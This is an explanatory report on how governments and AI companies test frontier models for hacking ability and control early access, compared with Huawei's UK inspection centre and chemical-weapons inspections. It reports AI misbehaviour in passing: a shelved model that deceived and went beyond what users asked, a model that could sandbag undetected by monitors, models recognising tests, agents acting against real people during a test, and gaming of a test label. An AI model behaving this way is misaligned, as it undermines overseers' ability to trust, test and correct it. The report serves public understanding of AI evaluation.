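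GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, that nobody was defending the network, and that the public version has safeguards the tested one lacked. Even so, eight months earlier the best model had succeeded in only three of ten attempts on a much weaker network.

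### Which findings made a difference

The clearest successes came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both changed products that people were using and said they did so because of what the evaluators found. The companies might have discovered some of the flaws themselves, but OpenAI's own testers had not found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent before its release.

No government finding described here is publicly known to have changed a release date. Anthropic had already decided to keep Mythos Preview from general release when it announced the model, before UK AISI published its April results. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but outsiders can't tell whether the results led OpenAI to strengthen its protections first. They also can't trace the effects of the NNSA's classified findings or of most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations.

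OpenAI's own tests did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the explanation from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what its users asked without checking with them. Shelving the model was probably expensive, since *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help.

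The decision shows that a company can act on a bad result without a government telling it to. But the outcome depended on OpenAI, which set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. If OpenAI had decided otherwise, CAISI would have had no power to stop the launch. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's attacks on the same day, and that model stayed on sale.

A company's own testers have advantages over officials in getting a release changed. They can start while the model is still in training, they see everything, and they report to the people who set the launch date. Officials usually arrive later, when a delay costs more. Work by OpenAI's own experts led the company to put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of hacking risk, "Critical", which obliged it to strengthen its safeguards even for use inside the company.

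Some findings are easier for a company to fix than others. It can repair a hole in a filter within a day and keep its launch date. A dangerous ability is harder to remove, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also lets it find weaknesses for the network's owner. A government that learns of such an ability may do more good by warning possible victims than by asking the company for a fix. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

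Testing can also get credit for changes that were already under way. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August 2026, weeks after agents broke into real companies during tests. But the president had ordered the framework on 2 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### Why a reassuring result can be wrong

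Time and money limit every test. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on a cyber range. The model was still making progress when it ran out, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. A criminal group or a foreign government could pay for a longer attempt.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the effort testers put in. Irregular, a private security company, tested the model before release on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, but none of its attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave the model much more time and let it use up to 64 helper agents. It broke into a well-protected browser after 29 hours, then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. The comparison is loose because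 the targets differed, but a tester with only Irregular's results could have put the model in a lower risk category.

A short testing period has the same effect. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted more than three months, compared with the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. Anthropic found that evaluators discovered more complicated flaws when they kept testing the same system. Short tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has an 89% chance of missing it. That behaviour could still occur often in use, because customers may give a popular model thousands of tasks every minute.

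Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to hide its abilities and evade detection, it could also deliberately underperform without the company's monitors noticing. This is evidence that the model can do so, but much weaker evidence that it does so unprompted.

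Tests can also lead to the opposite mistake, because a model that thinks everything around it is made up may take risks it would avoid if it believed real people were involved. After the July incident, UK AISI couldn't be certain when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. The same uncertainty applies to the 29.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra, since the whole test was a simulation. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may be able to tell these cases apart, but this becomes less likely as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

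Some tests go wrong for more ordinary reasons. In one biology test, OpenAI gave models five candidate proteins and asked which would work, without telling them that only one did. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from a label left in the test software. In a hacking test, the model failed to exploit the weakness it was given, then used a different one it had learned in training. OpenAI retired the first test and warned that scores on the second might be too high. An outside evaluator would struggle to spot either problem without detailed records of each run.

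Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on that hacking test even at its lowest setting, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. UK AISI had said in April that it would need ranges with active defenders. Zero Energy had better security but still had nobody watching the network, and two models have now beaten it.

Finally, a model's abilities can grow after evaluators have finished testing it. Anthropic had an improved Mythos Preview within about a month of announcing the first. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Such an agent has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that only responds to questions, even if the weights haven't changed. CAISI can test models again after release, but only if it knows that a product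 has changed in a way that matters and has staff free to do the work.

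## Inspecting another party's secrets: Huawei equipment and chemical plants

Testers also need to know that the system they examined is the one people use. British security officials spent about ten years on this problem with telephone and broadband equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei showed them its source code, the instructions its programmers had written, which is deeper access than AI companies have publicly given any government evaluator. Chemical plant inspectors have the narrower job of checking that a plant isn't making weapons, under rules that keep them from learning much else.

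### A laboratory on the manufacturer's payroll

BT, Britain's main telephone company, took on Huawei as a supplier in 2005, and officials didn't tell ministers until the following year. Intelligence officials later warned that China might use weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. By 2010 other operators were buying from Huawei too, so the government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

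Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 in January 2013 and 39 by the end of 2019. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, a 2013 report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, still criticised the arrangement as "self-policing". Committee members said they had assumed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran the centre, and they wanted GCHQ to employ the staff.

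The national security adviser's review, published as the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), rejected the Intelligence and Security Committee's recommendation that GCHQ, rather than Huawei, employ the centre's staff. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have made it harder to show their code to outsiders. The review also warned that taxpayers could become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. GCHQ had earlier told the committee that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects, which was almost never opened to anyone else. The committee had replied that "almost never" meant Huawei did sometimes give outsiders access.

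The government kept the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll but added an oversight board, which began work in 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. GCHQ also took the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found only small lapses. In 2019, for instance, three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei before they had formally gone to the operators or to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that had taken over its cyber security work.

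That year the centre examined 42 products individually and four larger set-ups that combined several products, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. When the staff found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was of national significance, they could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, as they did in 2019.

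### Matching the code to the equipment

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can't easily read. The inspectors in Banbury studied the source code, but the equipment in Britain's networks ran the binaries. If Huawei had compiled those binaries from different code, by design or by accident, the inspectors would have been studying the wrong code.

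The remedy was for the centre to compile the source code itself and compare the result with the binary that Huawei shipped. The two files could differ, because a compiler may, for example, record the time it ran, but the inspectors had to be able to explain every difference. Engineers at the centre and the NCSC called this binary equivalence.

The centre took years to match even one product. It first tried in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset of the source code. Huawei withheld the software platform underneath its products until March 2012. In December 2016 it agreed to supply all the code, and it did so during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the inspectors had been reading incomplete code for about six years.

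Having all the code didn't solve the problem, because Huawei's engineers couldn't reliably produce the same binary twice. Some of the computers used for compiling still held files left over from earlier jobs, and some of the tools gave different results from the same input. By early 2018, after a great deal of work, the engineers could produce matching binaries for one of the four products in a trial. Network operators then found they couldn't install that version, because it depended on other software they didn't have.

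This was the main reason the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* could offer only "limited assurance". By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds, but Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei also gave Britain's four mobile operators five different versions of its 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each one.

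A match proves only that the inspectors read the right code. The code itself can still be terrible.

### What the inspectors found and what Huawei fixed

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators in 2018. For example, the software in a 4G base station used OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library. A well-run product would contain one up-to-date copy, but Huawei's contained 70 complete copies of four different versions, as well as 304 partial ones. A later release cut the complete copies to six but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

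The inspectors also found code that gave an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a reviewer who searched for the function by its original name would have missed it. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. The defects looked like the result of poor engineering, and the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them. Even so, any capable attacker could have exploited them.

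Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming how it wrote software. It said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that it had a high-level plan, but a year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible one. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes Huawei's progress on its commitments.

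| What Huawei had agreed to do | Position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| Give the inspectors complete source code | Done in 2017 |
| Supply software that the centre could match to its source code | Achieved for eight product builds, and promised for all network products sold in Britain from December 2020 |
| Work with operators to replace or update circuit boards running an outdated operating system | 52% done, 23% past the end of their supported life, 25% still to do |
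| Repair critical flaws in broadband equipment | Done, though the first repair introduced another serious weakness |
| Transform its software engineering | No overall improvement during 2020 |

Huawei mostly fixed the faults that the inspectors showed it, but it didn't convince them that it had changed the practices that caused them, so they expected to find more faults in each new product. That is why the board still gave only limited assurance in 2019 and 2020, even though the matching problem was getting smaller.

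The discovery of so many faults was partly a sign that the arrangement was working, as both Huawei and the NCSC said. Operators could protect themselves better because they knew where the equipment was weak, and the NCSC said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects so well. But the board had no formal say over Huawei's wider reforms, and operators could install products without the centre's approval. One installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move later to a version the centre could check, but it hadn't done so by the 2018 report.

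### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020, after receiving two critical reports, the government decided to let Huawei stay, but it barred "high risk" suppliers from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limited them to 35% of the part that connects phones and other devices. Six months later it reversed the decision. The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

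The official reason was a new American sanction, which in May 2020 restricted the supply to Huawei of chips and other items made anywhere in the world with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or build them with new, untested tools. The centre would then have had far more to examine with the same few dozen people, and might never have gained confidence in the results.

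The US sanctions also applied directly to the centre, because it belonged to Huawei's British company, which was on the sanctions list. Huawei could therefore no longer send it the affected equipment and binaries. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list, and its work continued. The government has since closed the oversight board in favour of what it calls stronger departmental governance, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

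Politics mattered too. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) reports that the government had given in to pressure from Washington and many of its own members of Parliament. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations also mentions the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The inspectors' findings probably played a supporting role. The NCSC cited Huawei's record as a reason to doubt that the company could redesign its products safely, but ministers had already known about that record in January, when they let Huawei stay.

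### How chemical plants keep their secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectors visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, because many useful chemicals can easily be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas. Chemical companies broadly supported the treaty, but worried that inspectors might learn trade secrets, such as how to make a profitable plastic.

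Governments and companies dealt with this by holding trial inspections at working plants from the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating, to find out what an inspector needed to see. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators. Britain also rehearsed surprise inspections at its own military sites, and found that a host could hide most of its secrets while still letting inspectors determine whether it had chemical weapons. The United States, which had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, later accepted a more limited version.

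The result was managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let inspectors check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets. The treaty spells out what a host may do when inspectors arrive to investigate a suspicion:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists
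- ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them

A host that holds something back must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. If it refuses to open a storage tank because the contents are a trade secret, for example, it might let them test a sample for nerve agents only.

Routine inspections follow similar principles. Plants handling the riskier industrial chemicals usually have a written agreement that settles in advance which areas and records inspectors will see. The inspectors can also set their analysis instrument to a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches, so they don't see the company's other ingredients.

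The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, also has to protect what its staff learn. Employees see confidential information only if their work requires it, and sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A country can reject an inspector it distrusts, but only before the OPCW announces an inspection. If information leaks, the head of the organisation must investigate.

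In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections among roughly 5,000 eligible plants, or about 5%. If it picked plants at random, each would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.95^10). It actually visits riskier plants more often. This is thin coverage compared with the HCSEC's work on Huawei, but the OPCW only has to establish whether a plant is making something it shouldn't.

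### The inspection nobody has asked for

The treaty also allows challenge inspections. Any member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any site there, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection in the almost thirty years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although several have accused others of breaking the treaty. The United States, for example, has accused Russia and Iran. In 2021 Britain and more than 40 other countries formally questioned Russia under the treaty about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but they didn't ask for an inspection.

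The most likely reason is that a failed search would help the accused. A host can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but it then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That gives it as long as five days to clean up, though the inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time. If they found nothing, a guilty government could say that the OPCW had cleared it. The accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and could expect a challenge to one of its own sites in return.

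The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some governments from cheating. But each year without one makes the first request look more like a hostile act. The EU AI Office could face the same difficulty if it evaluates models only from companies it already suspects. Its power to evaluate models would be easier to use if evaluations were routine.

### What carries over to AI

HCSEC's experience suggests that evaluators should judge an AI company partly by whether the same kinds of fault recur. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a day, but a quick repair is weak evidence about the next product. HCSEC learned more about Huawei's engineering by comparing two releases of the same base station software. UK AISI similarly compared GPT-6 Astra with two older models.

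The matching problem is easier for AI in one way. An evaluator can take a cryptographic hash of a model's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single number. If the company later showed that its servers were running weights with the same hash, the evaluator would know it had tested the weights in use. But because the servers belong to the company, the evaluator would have to inspect them or rely on chips that can certify what they are running.

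Weights are also only part of what customers use. The company can alter the standing instructions it gives the model, the filters around it and the tools it can reach without changing the weights. It may also compress the weights to save money, which changes the hash but may hardly affect the model's behaviour. Checking that the weights match therefore doesn't replace testing the public product.

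An easier check is to save the model's answers during testing and later put the same questions to the public version. If a substituted model would answer 1% of questions recognisably differently, an evaluator who asked 300 randomly chosen questions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference (1 − 0.99^300). Real models' answers vary anyway, so the evaluator would have to ask each question many times and compare the patterns. The check would also miss behaviour that appeared only in response to a secret phrase. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they provide for any check.

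Under managed access, a company that won't hand over its model could run the evaluator's test on its own machines and return only the scores, much as the blinded instrument shows only matches. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what the company may hide and what other evidence it must provide when it hides something. They should also agree that the evaluator chooses what to test. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of which Huawei products to examine, and the oversight board objected that nothing should restrict that choice.

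Such an agreement can't bind a third country. American sanctions stopped Huawei from supplying its own inspectors in Britain, and in 2026 the US government briefly asked American developers to stop giving UK AISI unreleased models. Britain depended on foreign technology in both cases, and its agreements with the companies gave it little protection.

Inspectors can learn less by looking inside an AI model than by looking inside Huawei's equipment. An engineer who reads a router's source code can point to a line that copies data without checking its length, and explain how an attacker would use it, although GCHQ told Parliament that nobody could be sure of catching every flaw in over a million lines of code. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model as it answers, but they can't read its weights and list what it is able to do. An evaluator who has the weights still has to learn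 mostly by running the model, and may miss an ability that nobody thought to test. Chemical inspectors have an easier task than Huawei's inspectors or AI evaluators, because they have a list of the substances they are looking for.

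## Deciding who receives a new model first

A government that receives an AI model before its release can use it as well as test it, and can influence who gets it next. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives US officials a role in both. The order concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. A bank or power company that gets such a model early can look for weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have a similar tool.

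### What the order sets out

In the text that the White House issued, early access works in five steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold and counts as a covered frontier model. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
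3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
5. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so the public could wait well over a month. The wait could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum. The order would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology.

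One section of the order says that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit does not cover the rest of the order, and another part leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials kept off the partner list could not use the order to challenge them.

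### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, CyberScoop reported. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also lobbied against the draft, according to Kahn (2026). Another explanation was that the best-known chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

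The draft that Gizmodo published would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) correctly describes the signed version as a reduction in federal oversight, but almost all of the reduction comes from shortening that period. The draft already had the classified benchmark, the NSA director's decision, the joint choice of partners and the clause against licensing.

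### When the companies chose

Before the order, developers decided who got early access. Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, after deciding not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

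OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, with Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle among the first partners, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Daybreak relied less on keeping a model secret, since the public could already use GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave vetted defenders versions of it that refused less often. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary model refused to write an attack on a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but refused to run it on a live target, and the most permissive version did both. OpenAI said this last version was meant to refuse less often, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

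This approach lets a company include many more defenders, but it gives them less of a head start. It has also left the vetting to the company, even when the applicant was a government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up for its hacking model.

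### What happened in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar everyone except US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had been out for three days, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to people defending allied countries' networks. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

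The order did not prevent any of this, because its clause against licensing does not cover export controls. Insurance Journal (2026) published the argument that the administration had created the licensing regime it had just disclaimed. That is a fair description of what Anthropic faced during those 18 days.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began with 20 partners on 26 June and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

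OpenAI complied but objected in public. It said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). Shortly before GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026).

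### The dispute over Gold Eagle

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One said that future releases would need explicit government approval of each partner, which left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt. The story linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that week. An anonymous source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access. A White House official replied that all testing was "voluntary" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

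The claim about Gold Eagle is the weakest part of the story. The White House announcement (2026) describes a clearinghouse where agencies and companies pool reports of software flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. It does not mention approving access to models. The executive order creates the clearinghouse in one section and provides for choosing partners in another. The source may have confused the two, or officials may have planned to run both through the same programme.

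CNBC's broader claim is better supported because Altman had described government approval of individual customers three weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, treats it as settled that partner lists require government approval, but two anonymous sources and one staff memo are not enough to prove it.

The White House and CNBC's sources can both be right. No law required OpenAI to ask permission, but by late June the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's two best models. After seeing that, few companies would find it easy to refuse a request from the same administration.

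Later events didn't settle who chooses the first recipients. The White House finished its framework in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework reportedly gives the review to several officials instead of a single office. It would also have the government keep models in high-security storage and log everyone who uses them. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one (Axios' *Scoop*, 4 August 2026). In September companies were competing for partner status without knowing how to get it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

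Company-run access has continued. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into a larger programme that has three levels of access and takes applications from security teams. Anthropic did not mention any government approval of applicants, though officials may still influence decisions in private.

### Britain's place in the queue

Whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner soon became a practical question. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". UK AISI, which had tested earlier Mythos models, didn't get it. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to *White House wants US review before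 UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. The official said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model" and added that the developers were American companies. The policy can't have excluded Britain completely, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. The official may have meant only that the United States went first.

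Testing a model second is of little use, however, if the developer releases it as soon as the first tester has finished. OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days before Politico's story (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If the request covered these models, British testers lost the chance to test them before customers could use them.

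Security is one argument for a queue, because each extra organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place it could leak from. UK AISI had also had an accident in July, when models it was testing acted against real people, though the US official didn't mention this. But British and American hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so both countries benefit when British testers find a flaw early. UK AISI also publishes far more than CAISI does, so delaying its work leaves the public with less independent evidence.

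The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. UK AISI's later work suggests that the report was right, at least for OpenAI. On 1 December the institute published tests of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked the public model's safeguards, so OpenAI was giving it privileged access again. The tests don't show whether the institute got that model before customers did, or whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

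### What 30 days means for a developer

Thirty days can be a large part of a model's time on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-5.6 was the newest of the three for 56 days.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to the first partners on 26 June and to the public 13 days later. Suppose that it had instead first given the model to the government on 26 June, that officials had kept it for the full period, and that the partners had then had it for the same 13 days before the public.

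| | What happened | With a 30-day window | With the 90-day window in the May draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners get GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 26 July | 24 September |
| Everyone gets GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 8 August | 7 October |
| Time before GPT-6 Astra replaces it | 56 days | 26 days | None |

The 30-day window would have cut the model's time as OpenAI's newest by more than half and let a Chinese competitor get ahead. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 17 July, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with GPT-5.6. Under the 90-day window, GPT-5.6 would have been out of date before even the partners received it, which makes the industry's opposition to the May draft easier to understand.

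The table assumes that GPT-6 Astra would have kept its original release date. If the government held every new model for 30 days, the gaps between releases wouldn't change. Customers would get each model a month later, and any competitor outside the scheme would gain a month.

A developer can reduce the delay by sending officials the model while its own staff are still testing it. The order allows this by letting developers approach the government about unfinished models. But officials would then test an earlier version than the one customers get, and a month can make a big difference, as it did for Mythos Preview.

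### Time to repair

The administration says it wants models early mainly for self-defence. When Trump signed the order, the White House said that it would help secure critical infrastructure and the government's own systems, and denied that it was overseeing all new models, according to Fortune (2026).

Glasswing provides good evidence that a head start is useful. Anthropic reported that within a month, most of its partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic is promoting its own product, but it says that the makers of OpenBSD have fixed that flaw.

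Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A government department that finds a flaw in commercial software usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, so after 30 days the department may have a long list of problems it can't yet solve.

The other objection is that giving some defenders a head start delays access for the rest. By UK AISI's measure, downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so someone defending a small company has roughly that long to use a powerful closed model before attackers can run a similar one without safeguards. If officials hold the closed model back for 30 days and the downloadable one still arrives on time, that defender loses between a seventh and a quarter of that time. The delay is therefore easiest to justify when officials and partners use it to repair software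 that everyone depends on.

### Knowing what rivals will soon have

Early access also helps officials predict what hostile governments and criminals will be able to do. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Testing an American model that month could therefore show what attackers will have by spring 2027. The NSA can also run the same benchmark on downloadable Chinese models, without anyone's permission, to see how quickly those models are catching up.

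It will learn much less about foreign models that their developers keep closed. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers abroad may not want to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object. American companies have a commercial worry, because the same officials may see unfinished work from several competitors, and a leak could do a company more damage than a month's delay. The order calls for confidentiality and protection against untrustworthy insiders, but leaves each developer to negotiate the details.

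### Influence over competition

Companies have a commercial interest in who receives a new model first. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major business customers among the first users. The government has more reason to consider a rural hospital or a small water company that will never be a big customer, and the order tells agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate.

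But officials who choose the partners also decide which companies get a commercial advantage. A cybersecurity firm that has the strongest model a month before its competitors can offer customers a better service, and perhaps keep them. Ropes & Gray says the framework may in effect create a tiered system. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large developers had a further advantage in August because they saw the framework and most open-source developers didn't. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would remove much of this problem and need not reveal anything about the classified tests.

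The framework also favours open developers because it would exempt lower-cost open models from the review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), so their makers would avoid the delay. The exemption is harder to justify on security grounds, since nobody can recall a downloadable model after its release. It makes more sense if open models stay months behind closed ones, because officials will already have seen similar abilities.

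The government could also use its influence against a company it dislikes. In June the Commerce Department was blocking Anthropic's best models while the company was on a Pentagon blacklist. Concern about hacking probably explains the block better than hostility to Anthropic does, since the administration restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, but an outsider might reasonably suspect that the block and the blacklist were connected.

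Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks was still opposed after the restrictions on OpenAI. He warned that departing from its "pro-innovation" strategy would be dangerous for the United States, and he saw the release of Kimi K3 as proof that he was right. Moonshot must have started building the model well before June, so a few weeks' delay can't explain why it is strong, but delays could help Moonshot win customers.

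### Using the model to attack

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and a model that finds flaws is useful for both. The Congressional Research Service says the review window would give agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

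The security case is that an agency can't prepare for an attack it doesn't understand, and that other governments will use similar models whatever the United States does. People who accept that the NSA should spy on foreign governments will probably want it to have good tools.

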